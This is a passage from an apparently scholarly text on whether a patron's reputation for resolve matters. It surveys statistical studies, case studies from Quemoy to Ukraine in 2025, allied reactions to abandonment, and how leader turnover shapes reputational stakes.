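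Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, make a related complaint about what the sceptics tested. In Mercer's version of deterrence theory, a state's behaviour in the last crisis should determine what others expect of it in the next. Harvey and Mitton know of no prominent deterrence theorist who thinks past behaviour is all that matters. Even Schelling, Mitton notes, wrote that the value of "face" is not absolute and that preserving it is not worth every sacrifice. Schelling thought reputation was especially important in what he called continuous negotiations, where the same two parties expect to keep bargaining with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

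This is fair to Schelling, but Rusk and many other officials held something close to the extreme view. The sceptics' evidence counts heavily against that view, but much less against the milder claim that adversaries learn something from a retreat when the next case resembles it.

### Crises that never happen

The sceptics mostly studied crises, and a crisis begins only if someone decides to challenge the patron. If the patron's reputation deters the adversaries who would have given way, the crises that still occur will involve the most determined adversaries.

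Suppose a patron has ten potential challengers. Four want something so badly that they will challenge the patron whatever its reputation, and will not back down. The other six are opportunists who challenge it only if they expect it to give way, and who retreat once it mobilises its forces. If the patron has a strong reputation, it faces only the four determined challengers, and its threats fail every time. If it has a weak reputation, all ten challenge it and the six opportunists retreat, so its threats succeed 60 percent of the time. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that a strong reputation makes threats less effective, although it prevented six of the ten possible crises.

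In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reports that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always followed through when it threatened another state during a crisis to change that state's behaviour. If a record of following through were enough, these threats should have worked, but after the Cold War they failed more often than not. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that reputation has its clearest effect before a crisis, when a challenger has little else to go on. Once a crisis starts, mobilisation and diplomacy provide newer information. Chamberlain's research may therefore miss much of reputation's effect, because it looks at threats made during crises.

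Patrons also choose when to retreat. Leaders try hard to avoid retreats they expect to be disastrous, so the retreats that do take place may be the ones they expected to be fairly harmless. Even if those retreats did little damage, the ones that leaders refused to make might have done more.

### Two centuries of disputes

To get round some of these problems, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) examined whether countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They used a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each year, they checked whether one country in a pair had started a dispute with the other.

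They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force. Its score was 1 the following year and then fell by 0.1 a year to 0, because they expected the effect to fade. They controlled for military capabilities, democracy, alliances, great-power status and whether the two countries were neighbours.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Part of this difference arose because countries involved in many disputes have more chances both to yield and to be challenged. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for the number of recent disputes, the yielding country was still more than twice as likely to face a challenge. The effect remained statistically significant when they compared the same pair of countries over time.

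They also found that countries without a military victory in the previous ten years were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than countries that had won the year before. This tests resolve less cleanly, because a victory also shows that a country's army is good.

The results for onlookers matter more for clients. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country to which the target had yielded, the increase in the chance of a challenge after a retreat dropped from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. The effect also depended on the issue. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while the effect of yielding over other matters was far smaller and not quite statistically significant.

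A 60 percent rise in the chance of a challenge can still do a patron little harm. Suppose a patron has five rivals, each with a 2 percent chance of challenging it in any year. If a retreat raises each chance by 60 percent, it adds 5 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.06 expected challenges in the first year. If the effect fades evenly over ten years, the total is about 0.33, or one extra challenge for every three retreats. Saving a client just to prevent these challenges would be worthwhile only if a challenge would hurt the patron more than three times as much as saving the client would. This is only a rough guide, because the figures for the rivals are invented and the study's results are not specific to patrons that abandoned clients.

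Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that the study does not measure reputation. A reputation exists in the minds of observers, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data record only how disputes ended. In her view, they have shown merely that states that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. Inferring more requires assuming that governments around the world drew the same conclusion from each dispute, when even the participants often disagree about who won.

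The critic is right that the data contain no direct evidence of anyone's beliefs. Her claim that the study measures performance in war is less convincing, because the main measure covers only countries that gave in without fighting. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo chose this measure, along with outright victory, because they thought observers would find those outcomes least ambiguous. If yielding were only a sign of general weakness, countries that yielded over trade or fishing should also have faced many more territorial challenges, and the evidence for that was weak.

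But factors other than reputation could explain the pattern. Contested borders may cause a country both to yield over territory more often and to face further claims. A concession can also weaken a country's frontier, which makes the next attack easier. This would be the local mechanism of the domino theory, and it could work without anyone changing their mind about the country's resolve.

### What Milošević and Saddam Hussein expected

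Case studies can supply some of the evidence about adversaries' beliefs that is missing from the statistics. Harvey and Mitton examine Bosnia between 1992 and 1995, Kosovo in 1998–99 and Iraq from 1991 to 2003. In each, the United States confronted a much weaker opponent that had seen it use force before.

In Bosnia, NATO began a large bombing campaign against Serb forces on 30 August 1995. It paused on 1 September for peace talks, but the Serb commander Ratko Mladić refused to withdraw his heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. Harvey and Mitton attribute his refusal partly to earlier occasions when NATO and the United Nations had backed down or stopped bombing too soon. The bombing resumed on 5 September, and by 14 September the Serb leaders had agreed to withdraw the weapons. This fits the idea that Mladić revised a low opinion of NATO's resolve, but he may also have given in because the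 bombs were doing more and more damage.

Three years later the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević that he faced massive bombing over Kosovo. Milošević replied that he was sure the bombing would be "very polite". Harvey and Mitton think he was drawing on the limited air campaigns in Bosnia and Iraq, and on signs in several earlier conflicts that Americans would not accept casualties. But he was negotiating, so he had a reason to sound unafraid.

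The evidence about Saddam Hussein is better, because it includes comments preserved in Iraqi records. He remarked that the United States had left Lebanon immediately after some of its marines were killed there in 1983. American forces had also stopped short of Baghdad in 1991 and bombed Iraq in 1998 without invading. According to Harvey and Mitton, he expected similar limits in 2003. He had welcomed these decisions but still read them as evidence of American character, contrary to what Mercer's theory predicts.

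Pfundstein Chamberlain agrees that Saddam considered America's past conduct, but concludes that a reputation for carrying out threats was not enough to make him give in. Saddam believed that the United States would attack and chose to resist anyway. She distinguishes the willingness to start military action from the willingness to bear its costs and inflict violence on the enemy. Saddam apparently thought the United States had plenty of the first but too little of the second.

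The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that Saddam had a view of how Americans behave in wars. This should worry a patron that hopes to protect its reputation at little risk, since air strikes on behalf of a client may show that the patron keeps its word but also strengthen the belief that it will not risk its soldiers.

These cases have their own selection problem. Harvey and Mitton study only leaders whose defiance forced the United States to confront them. Other leaders may have drawn the same lesson from Lebanon but decided not to take the risk, or may never have thought about Lebanon.

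### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross "a red line". According to Harvey and Mitton, Syrian forces carried out eleven chemical attacks without an American response before the sarin attack of 21 August 2013, which killed about 1,400 people near Damascus. Obama then threatened air strikes, and Secretary of State John Kerry said following through mattered deeply to American credibility.

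Menon (2013), in *Don't Use US Credibility as a Reason to Attack Syria*, noticed that much of the debate over a strike on Syria was about other countries. Supporters warned that Iran and North Korea would draw conclusions from American inaction. Opponents responded by citing the work of Hopf, Mercer and Press. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quoted Mercer's finding that leaders before the First World War and in the Korean War worried about their reputations but were often mistaken. Christopher Fettweis wrote of a "mountain of research" showing that earning credibility does not bring later success.

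The strikes never took place. Obama asked Congress for authorisation, and a Senate committee approved a draft resolution in early September. Kerry then remarked at a press conference that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea, and Assad agreed to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and to let inspectors oversee the destruction of his stockpile.

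Harvey and Mitton call this a clear success for coercive diplomacy, and think America's record in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq helped make the threat believable. But after eleven unanswered attacks, Assad should have concluded that this particular threat was empty. If reputation explains why he gave way, America's wars elsewhere must have influenced him more than his own experience with the same American president over the previous year. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that reputation has its strongest effect when the same two parties face each other again.

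The outcome is also hard for Press's theory to explain. The theory says that a threat should not be believable when the country making it has no major interest at stake, and critics of the strikes had argued that the United States had none in Syria. Press could reply that the United States had overwhelming power and did not need much at stake to carry out a short bombing campaign. The American warships in the Mediterranean and the Senate vote also gave Assad new information, which might have persuaded him whatever he thought of Obama's record.

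The success was less complete than it looked in 2013. Mitton acknowledges strong evidence that Syrian government forces later used chlorine, which was not among the declared weapons. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the government.

Many American critics saw the lack of air strikes in Syria as a retreat and later blamed it for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of *Russia in Global Affairs*, said it was "totally clear" that the Syrian and Ukrainian crises were unrelated. He was not speaking for Vladimir Putin, and a Russian commentator might not want to admit that American weakness had influenced Moscow. But Mitton, who generally argues that reputation matters, also thinks the two crises were too different for much credibility to transfer between them.

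Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask whether Obama showed weakness by not attacking or resolve by making Assad give up his chemical weapons. They designed their statistical measure to avoid outcomes this unclear. Most cases in which a client complains of abandonment are probably unclear too, because the patron usually offers a substitute for what the client wanted.

### From whether to when

In their review *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020, in print 2021), Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler see newer books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters in world politics. They ask when observers are most likely to draw conclusions about it. They think researchers still know too little about the psychology of those observers and pay too much attention to resolve at the expense of other kinds of reputation. Yarhi-Milo also wrote the 2015 statistical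 study, so the review is not neutral on the dispute.

NIDS likewise reports that the prevailing view in 2024 was that reputation can significantly affect deterrence. It lists several open questions, including how long a reputation lasts and how it interacts with new events. These gaps matter for any estimate of L.

Yarhi-Milo's essay in Foreign Affairs (2024) shows how much judgments of resolve depend on the observer. Some people saw the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 as a lack of resolve. Others could have seen it as evidence that President Biden keeps his word, since he had promised to leave. By contrast, North Korea's frequent threats helped it look resolute, but its failure to carry them out made it look dishonest, according to research by Van Jackson that she describes.

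Observers may also discount behaviour that seems intended to impress them. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States did not retaliate. William Rogers, then secretary of state, explained that the powerful must be more restrained than the weak. An observer who believed him might have seen the decision as a sign of strength, but one who suspected him of hiding weakness would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Robert Jervis called this the reputation paradox. Similarly, an adversary that thinks a patron is helping a client only for show may not expect the patron to help the next one.

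Yarhi-Milo doubts that anyone outside Moscow can know how much America's record influenced Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022. She makes the same point about Xi Jinping and Taiwan. She thinks a country's past matters, but less than its current signals. She also criticises American officials for assuming that every government interprets American actions the same way.

A client's warning about emboldened enemies is therefore most plausible when the same adversary could make a similar demand of another ally. Estonia has better grounds than Taiwan for saying that Russia's success in Ukraine would endanger it, since Russia would again be the challenger and territory might again be at stake. But Estonia belongs to NATO and Ukraine does not, so Russian leaders could easily conclude that the United States would fight for Estonia even after refusing to fight for Ukraine.

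## What other allies conclude when one is abandoned

Clients that warn a patron about its credibility often point to its other allies, as Taiwan did in the 1970s. These allies have good reason to watch, since the patron might one day treat them the same way. American officials usually assumed that all their allies wanted the United States to stand by any ally in trouble. Henry tested this assumption by examining what seven American allies said and did during the First Taiwan Strait Crisis.

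### Seven allies and Quemoy

On 3 September 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy, an offshore island that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held, more than a hundred miles from Taiwan. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to help hold the island even if it contributed little to the defence of Taiwan, because the Communists had gained so much prestige by defeating France in Indochina that spring. President Eisenhower thought the island was "not really important except psychologically". Yet Dulles told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that stopping an all-out assault might take nuclear weapons.

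Henry argues that allies want a patron whose interests match their own. If so, they should have urged Washington to stand by Chiang only if they also wanted the islands held, whereas allies who wanted a patron loyal to everybody should have urged it regardless. Henry considers the crisis a hard test for his theory because Washington and its allies all regarded Communist China as an adversary and American officials were already anxious about their prestige.

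Britain wanted Chiang to give up the islands. Eden saw "no conceivable strategic importance" in them and hoped to put as much water as possible between the two Chinese sides. Britain and New Zealand worked with Washington on a plan for a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations. A New Zealand diplomat thought Britain had joined the plan largely to restrain the Americans.

In January 1955, after Communist forces attacked the Tachen Islands, north of Quemoy, Eisenhower decided to help the Nationalists evacuate them and to guarantee Quemoy publicly in return. Dulles told Chiang's ambassador about the plan. The British objected that a public guarantee would encourage the Nationalists to stay on Quemoy, so Washington went back on its word to Chiang. It made the guarantee secret and warned him that it might disown the promise if he leaked it.

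Eisenhower still argued, in a letter to Prime Minister Winston Churchill, that if Chiang had to retreat again, the peoples of Korea, Japan and the Philippines might decide to make the best terms they could with the Communists. The British were not persuaded, and in March Eden said privately that "not one percent of British people" would support a war over the islands. Canada warned Dulles that the Americans would fight alone if they used nuclear weapons against China. Australia worried that its own treaty with the United States might oblige it to respond if Chinese forces attacked Americans in the Taiwan Strait.

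Japan is the most telling case, because Dulles repeatedly cited it as a country that would lose heart. The American embassy in Tokyo reported instead that Japan wanted peace on almost any terms. Ambassador John Allison expected that if the United States stood aside and the islands were lost, most Japanese would be relieved or even praise the decision. He thought that American use of nuclear weapons might push Japan into neutrality and lead it to ask all American forces to leave. Japan had special reason to be afraid because the United States could use its bases there for a war with China without asking the Japanese government.

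Two of the seven allies wanted the United States to stand firm. A Philippine foreign affairs adviser, Felino Neri, told American diplomats that a retreat from the islands would mean "a retreat in all of Asia". The American embassy in Manila thought this fear was genuine but noted that most Filipinos assumed any fighting would stay local. South Korea's government hoped that a war over Taiwan would give it a chance to restart its war against the North. Its foreign minister also called Quemoy a symbol whose loss would have serious repercussions in Asia, a kind of warning that a patron worried about its reputation finds hard to ignore.

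By early April Eisenhower had decided not to defend the islands. A new survey had found that morale on Taiwan was better than he had feared, and he knew that standing firm was damaging more important alliances. He offered Chiang a division of American marines on Taiwan and a partial blockade of the Chinese coast if the Nationalists withdrew. Chiang refused, and the crisis ended only because Beijing unexpectedly offered to talk.

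In Henry's account, all seven allies drew conclusions from how Washington treated Chiang. The five that feared a war watched closely, and each sign of American support for Chiang made them expect more support for him. Only the two that wanted a firmer stand drew the conclusions Chiang would have wanted. They took little comfort from the defence treaty Washington signed with him in December and expected further retreats, which is the pattern Mercer predicts for disappointed allies.

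Washington could also disappoint South Korea and the Philippines without much risk. Henry points out that neither had another protector to turn to, while losing Japan would have been a disaster.

The United States never handed over the islands, so the crisis shows what allies wanted beforehand but not how they would have felt afterwards. Henry reasons that they would not have encouraged disloyalty if they had thought it revealed something bad about the American character. This only partly resolves the problem, because an ally can welcome the abandonment of another when it benefits and still worry about being abandoned itself.

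Simón also points out that the treaty with Chiang was deliberately vague about whether it covered the islands, so we may learn little from the case about what happens when a patron breaks a clear promise. He thinks Henry's theory does not explain how allies view a patron's other commitments in peacetime, when they form most of their judgments about its protection. He adds that an ally may not mind if its patron behaves badly in a distant region, as long as the patron's forces remain available to protect the ally.

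### Saigon seen from Bonn, London and Paris

Ten years later, American officials again argued that distant allies needed to see the United States stand firm, this time in Vietnam. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, agreed. In June 1965 he told President Johnson that most Germans saw Vietnam as a test of how firmly the United States honoured its commitments, and he compared Saigon to Berlin. His account strongly supported the view of McNaughton, who gave reputation 70 percent of the weight among American aims in Vietnam.

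But Erhard had a motive to say this. He had made close relations with Washington a priority after his predecessor, Konrad Adenauer, sided with France in its quarrels with the Americans. Agreeing about Vietnam was also easier than fighting there. When Johnson pressed him for two battalions that December, he did not send them. Polls found that some 88 percent of West Germans opposed sending troops. West Germany eventually sent a civilian hospital ship.

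French President Charles de Gaulle thought the Vietnam War was unwinnable and that it drew away American resources Europe needed. British Prime Minister Harold Wilson supported the war in public but would not send soldiers, even though President Johnson reportedly told him that a platoon of bagpipers would be enough. None of America's European allies sent troops. If they had believed their own safety depended on the outcome in Saigon, we might expect at least one of them to have helped.

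Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel, writing for the Modern War Institute, argue that the Vietnam War made European allies trust the United States less. They find that Britain, France and West Germany feared from the start that the war would tie up forces needed in Europe. As it dragged on, these allies also began to fear what the two call "unconscious abandonment", in which Americans would be too weary after Vietnam to fight another long war, even for Europe. Their argument challenges a claim that H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112* traces to Glenn Snyder's 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. Snyder reasoned that a patron willing to fight for a place of little value would surely fight for its more important allies.

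The Vietnam War was supposed to reassure West Germany, but it gave the Germans a concrete reason to worry by making the United States more willing to threaten them with abandonment. West Germany had agreed to buy American weapons to offset the cost of keeping American troops on its soil. The war strained the American budget, and when West Germany fell behind on its purchases, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara threatened in May 1966 to withdraw some of those troops.

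Krebs and Spindel say that American demands for help in Vietnam led to the collapse of Erhard's government in 1966, and that his successors then sought better relations with the Soviet bloc. This overstates Vietnam's role. The demands probably weakened Erhard, but he also faced a recession and a split in his own party, and German leaders had their own reasons to seek an understanding with Moscow, such as their hope of reuniting the country.

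The allies could reasonably have wished that the United States had never sent an army to Vietnam and still have worried about how it would leave, so their dislike of the war does not show that they would have welcomed an American defeat. Edward Heath's Conservative government, which took office in Britain in 1970, cautioned against leaving too early.

### After the fall of Saigon

Southeast Asian governments saw the United States abandon South Vietnam in 1975. Brookings' *The fall of Saigon* describes their leaders as shocked, mostly by the speed of the collapse and the way the Americans left. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore told President Ford that May that the Thais were accusing the United States of having no morals and that the Malaysians were frightened.

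The allies' policies changed less suddenly than their mood. *America's Alliances After Trump* (2021) traces their anxiety to 1969, when President Nixon announced on Guam that the United States would keep its treaty commitments but play a smaller part in Asia. His administration then prepared to remove 20,000 troops from South Korea, 17,000 from Japan and 16,000 from Thailand. According to Brookings, Southeast Asian governments had been planning for an American withdrawal ever since. Malaysia, the most pessimistic, expected it to be almost complete by 1975 and opened relations with Beijing in 1974, a year before Saigon fell.

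Thailand and the Philippines recognised Beijing in 1975, partly because they had lost confidence in the United States. Thailand also wanted China to help it resist Vietnam, stop supporting Communist rebels in Thailand, and trade. The Philippine foreign secretary, Carlos Romulo, told Henry Kissinger that his government understood the American position. "You had to do what you had to do," he said, and explained that President Ferdinand Marcos felt it was time to recognise Beijing. The Philippine government was adjusting to lower expectations of Washington, and Romulo showed no sign of wanting to punish the United States for disloyalty.

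Indonesia responded by asking the United States for more support. President Suharto visited Washington in July 1975 to discuss the American commitment to the region, and his government wanted help modernising its armed forces. Other governments in the region thought Thailand and Malaysia now needed American assistance against their own insurgents. The fall of one client had given the others a new argument for aid. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says the Ford administration reaffirmed its commitment to its main East Asian allies. Such reassurance burdens the patron even if no ally defects.

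*An Imperial Recessional*, an essay defending the domino theory, gives a darker account. It reports that Australia and Japan raised serious questions about American guarantees, and that the Philippines and South Korea did so more sharply. It also says Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore were moving towards an accommodation with Hanoi. This is compatible with Suharto's request for arms, because a government can be polite to a dangerous neighbour while buying weapons to resist it. But questions and polite gestures are much weaker evidence of lost allies than a cancelled treaty would be.

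An ally's opinion of its patron can fall a long way without any change in its alignment, such as its treaties, bases or choice of arms supplier. In 1975 opinion fell almost everywhere in the region, but alignment changed much less outside Thailand. A patron that treats every complaint as the first step towards defection will therefore overestimate L, the reputational stake.

### What breaking a treaty costs

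Statistical studies can cover more than the few cases historians know best. Between 1816 and 1944, states failed to honour about a quarter of the alliance commitments that war put to the test. If other governments held these failures against them, those states should have found it harder to form new alliances.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, moved the study of reputation from crises to alliances. He compared pairs of states and recorded whether each state's current leader had kept or broken earlier alliance commitments. Leaders who had broken them were less likely to form new alliances. His measure resets with each new leader, so it captures the leader's reputation more than the country's. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, object that his models do not consider how power and democracy might alter the effect. This is a serious gap for the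 study of patrons, because a weak state may accept a very powerful protector even if that protector has broken past commitments.

*Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Mark Crescenzi and his co-authors, measures each state's alliance history and finds that governments prefer partners that have kept their promises. The paper treats reputation as something governments weigh together with more immediate concerns, such as a common enemy, so a good record makes a state more attractive but doesn't decide the choice by itself.

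A broken promise may also affect the terms of an alliance. In a 2012 study of how states design two-member alliances, Michaela Mattes found that partners of similar strength were more likely to add safeguards when one of them had broken a treaty before. This was much less true of alliances between strong and weak states. Clients may want safeguards just as much, but they have little power to insist on them.

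The circumstances of the broken promise also matter. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a violation is informative only if reliable and unreliable states would have behaved differently. In hard times even a reliable state may break its word, so observers should give less weight to a violation committed then.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patron is unreliable. When staying with an ally is easy, a reliable patron abandons it 5 percent of the time and an unreliable one 40 percent of the time. If the patron leaves under those conditions, the observer should raise the estimate to 89 percent. If staying is hard, and the rates are instead 40 and 60 percent, the estimate should rise only to 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why patrons that leave emphasise how hard it was to stay, and why the clients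 they abandon say it would have been easy.

The penalty for breaking a treaty has limits. *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, a 2019 follow-up to LeVeck and Narang's work, cites all four of the studies above as evidence that states continue to form alliances with unreliable partners. States may do so because they have no better option, or because even doubtful support is worth having.

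Henry instead criticizes such studies because they mostly examine how alliances form and reveal little about how existing ones change. Client leverage depends largely on existing alliances. In 1975, the United States needed to keep Japan and West Germany more than it needed new allies, and a state that would hesitate to sign a treaty with an unreliable patron may still be reluctant to end one it already has. The studies also count broken treaties, so they leave out clients like Ukraine and Afghanistan, whose patron never signed a mutual defence treaty with them.

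### Kabul in 2021

The Afghan government fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021, as American troops were leaving after twenty years. Many commentators expected allies to lose faith in the United States. Kuni Miyake, an adviser to Japan's prime minister, told Asia Times that the damage to the alliance might be smaller than people thought. He blamed President Ashraf Ghani and his circle for failing to help their own country, and said Japan too would end up like Afghanistan if it lacked the will to defend itself.

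Miyake was speaking to a journalist while his government depended on American protection, so he would probably have sounded calm whatever he thought. Governments' later actions are better evidence. A month after Kabul fell, Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, a deal that would tie its navy to the United States for decades. In May 2022 Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, whose security rests largely on American power.

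Neither decision shows that the withdrawal from Afghanistan did no harm. Australia had been negotiating for months before Kabul fell, and Finland and Sweden were reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All three might have trusted the United States more if it had left Afghanistan in better order. But if the withdrawal had seriously damaged confidence in American protection, it would be odd for three governments to risk so much on it within nine months of Kabul's fall.

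### Ukraine and the European allies in 2025

In 2025 the United States put pressure on a partner whose fate European governments cared about much more. On 28 February President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued in front of reporters at the White House. A few days later Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. It resumed both on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a temporary ceasefire.

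European leaders responded quickly. On 5 March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he would open a debate about using France's nuclear weapons to protect other European countries. Two days later Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should consider options related to nuclear weapons. Germany changed its constitution that month to allow far more borrowing for defence. At a summit in The Hague in June, NATO members set a target of spending 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035.

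This looks like the reaction clients warn about, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the treatment of Ukraine. Trump had also questioned whether he would defend NATO members that spent too little, and had threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, so Europeans had more direct evidence of how he might treat them. A Russian victory would also have brought Russian forces closer to several of them. This is the local mechanism of the domino theory, and it would have frightened them even if they had trusted Washington completely.

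Alignments changed less than the rhetoric suggested. No country left NATO in 2025, and that summer European governments began paying for American weapons to send to Ukraine. They were preparing for less American help while trying to keep as much as they could.

Trump had demanded higher European defence spending. Henry notes that a patron can benefit from its allies' doubts if those doubts lead them to do something it wants. L can then be small or even negative, at least while the patron values the extra spending more than the influence it loses. Krebs and Spindel warn that allies who rely less on a patron also listen to it less. If an ally built its own nuclear weapons, the patron could come to regret having frightened it.

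### When one ally's fate moves the others

Allies seem to react most strongly when their position resembles that of the abandoned country. In May 1950 Japan sent a secret delegation to Washington to say it wanted American forces to stay after the postwar occupation ended. Japan was worried because the United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea the year before and was wavering in its support for Chiang's government. When President Carter planned to withdraw troops from South Korea in the 1970s, Japan began to cooperate more closely with Seoul. Despite what Erhard told Johnson, West European governments had much less reason to think their position resembled South Vietnam's.

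An ally has to share the abandoned client's stake in the outcome before it will feel abandoned too, and being nearby does not guarantee that it will. Japan and the Philippines both lie close to Taiwan, and both depended on the United States in 1955, but they wanted opposite things because they saw different dangers. The Philippines feared that an American retreat would continue until it reached them, and Japan feared that American bombing raids launched from its territory would bring Chinese retaliation.

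Allies also have more to learn if the leader who abandoned the client is still in office. *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023) discusses Danielle Lupton's research on reputations for resolve, which combines survey experiments with a study of how Khrushchev judged Eisenhower and Kennedy. Lupton finds that observers form separate views of individual leaders, and that these views are easiest to change early in a leader's time in office and hard to change once formed. A country's earlier reputation still affects how others see a new leader.

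Lupton studied resolve towards adversaries, and allies may judge loyalty differently. But Gibler's result for alliances also suggests that reputations belong to individual leaders, and this fits with Europeans' expectation in 2025 that Trump would treat them differently from Biden. If so, a client has most leverage over a new leader whose reputation is still forming, and much less over one who is about to leave office. Debs and colleagues point out that even the same leader may care about one issue and not another, so allies cannot assume that someone who gave up Afghanistan would also give up Japan.

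Allies draw milder conclusions if they think the client brought the loss on itself. Miyake blamed Afghanistan for its own loss, much as Biden had when he defended the withdrawal. Henry argues that a patron's refusal to support a reckless ally may not indicate whether it would defend even that same ally against an unprovoked attack. A patron that wants to leave therefore has a motive to blame the client, whether or not the client deserves it.

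## Why leaders differ in how much they care about reputation

In 2025 European governments expected different treatment from Trump than they had received from Biden, although the NATO treaty had not changed. If onlookers blame an individual leader for abandoning a client, much of the damage to reputation may disappear when that leader leaves office, but later leaders inherit the damage if onlookers blame the country. Leaders also differ in how much they care about either kind of damage, so two leaders of the same patron can respond differently to the same client.

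### The leader's reputation and the country's

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tried to measure leaders' reputations separately from countries' reputations in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. In 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through an online labour market and described a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. Country A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier crises with the same opponent. The researchers randomly varied whether A's current leader had been in charge then, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

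Respondents put the chance that country A would stand firm at 80 percent if it had stood firm before and 35 percent if it had backed down, a difference of 45 points. When a different leader had been in charge before, the difference was still 35 points, which must reflect the country's reputation. Having the same leader throughout added 24 points if the leader had complete control over foreign policy and 16 points if the leader had very little.

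A second experiment used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, adapted from a real war game. Iran's past conduct changed the estimates by 34 points. Keeping the same leader added 11 points if he was influential and 5 if he was not. The pattern was the same as in the first experiment, but the leader's share of the effect was much smaller.

The exact effect sizes are not reliable guides to real crises, because a short scenario puts the country's record in front of respondents. Renshon and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the effects than on their size. Governments may also reason differently from the respondents, who were members of the public.

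Still, the reputational stake, L, can differ between the leader and the country. Suppose a patron that drops a client loses 3 units a year while the responsible leader is in office and 2 a year afterwards, for ten years in total. If the leader has two years left, the country loses 2 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 22, but only 6 of that comes during the leader's term. If the leader has eight years left, the country loses 28, with 24 during the term. A departing leader who ignores what happens to successors will therefore undervalue the client's warning, even though the country has nearly as much to lose.

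New leaders may try to escape the reputation they inherit. When the Soviet Union began to discredit Stalin after his death, American officials wondered whether its leaders hoped to gain respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past".

### Why new leaders get tested

A new leader has an incentive to look firm whatever he privately thinks. His rivals know this, and they know he might give way. In *The Turnover Trap*, Wolford (2007) models this problem with successive leaders who differ in resolve, which only they can observe.

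Suppose a rival gains 4 if a leader yields to a demand and loses 3 if the leader fights. The rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the old leader would fight, so its expected gain from making the demand is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.6, and it makes no demand. It knows nothing about his successor and puts the chance at 50 percent, which raises the expected gain to 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and makes the demand worthwhile. But a successor who would rather yield may fight this time to discourage later demands, so the two sides can end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

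Binghamton University quotes the political scientist Amanda Licht as saying that the chance to force concessions from a weak new leader is tempting enough for rivals to risk a real conflict. In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Licht, Cathy Xuanxuan Wu and Scott Wolford argue that this danger arises only when there is real uncertainty about the new leader and an expectation of further dealings. One of the most likely settings is a democracy whose new leader has no ties to the predecessor's supporters. A US president who replaces one from the other party would seem to fit, while a vice president who takes over from an ally might not.

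There is some evidence that new leaders behave this way. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, compared leaders early in office with the same leaders later. He expected them to care more about their reputation at the start, when others know less about them and they have longer to benefit from a good one. The differences in their conflict behaviour fitted his predictions and were fairly large.

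In *Reputation for Resolve* (2021), Danielle Lupton studied how observers form these early impressions. In one experiment, participants dealt with a foreign leader over several stages and chose what information to open. Nearly 87 percent opened the leader's statements at the first stage, but only 60 percent looked at the leader's behaviour at the second stage and 45 percent at the third. Kathleen Powers, a reviewer in the roundtable by Debs and colleagues, points out that the results on behaviour therefore describe only the people who chose to look at it. This is a limitation, but busy officials may also stop looking once they have made up their minds.

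Tough talk seems to help a leader even when it proves empty. Brian Blankenship notes in the same roundtable that study participants judged a leader who backed down after resolute statements more favourably than one who backed down after conciliatory ones. Lupton's historical evidence is less favourable to bluffing. Kennedy talked tough in his campaign but wavered during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and Khrushchev revised his opinion of him only after repeated firm responses.

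A new leader in this position may look for a client to defend. According to the journalist James Reston, Kennedy told him after meeting Khrushchev in Vienna that June that the United States had to make its power credible, and that Vietnam looked like the place to do it. If Reston remembered correctly, South Vietnam benefited from a reputational problem that began in Cuba.

A new leader's concern for reputation does not guarantee a client leverage, because the leader can also show firmness by refusing the client's demands or through actions at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that domestic choices may shape a leader's international reputation as much as past foreign policy does. If so, defending a client is only one of several ways to look resolute, and the client has less leverage.

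### Leaders who watch how they appear

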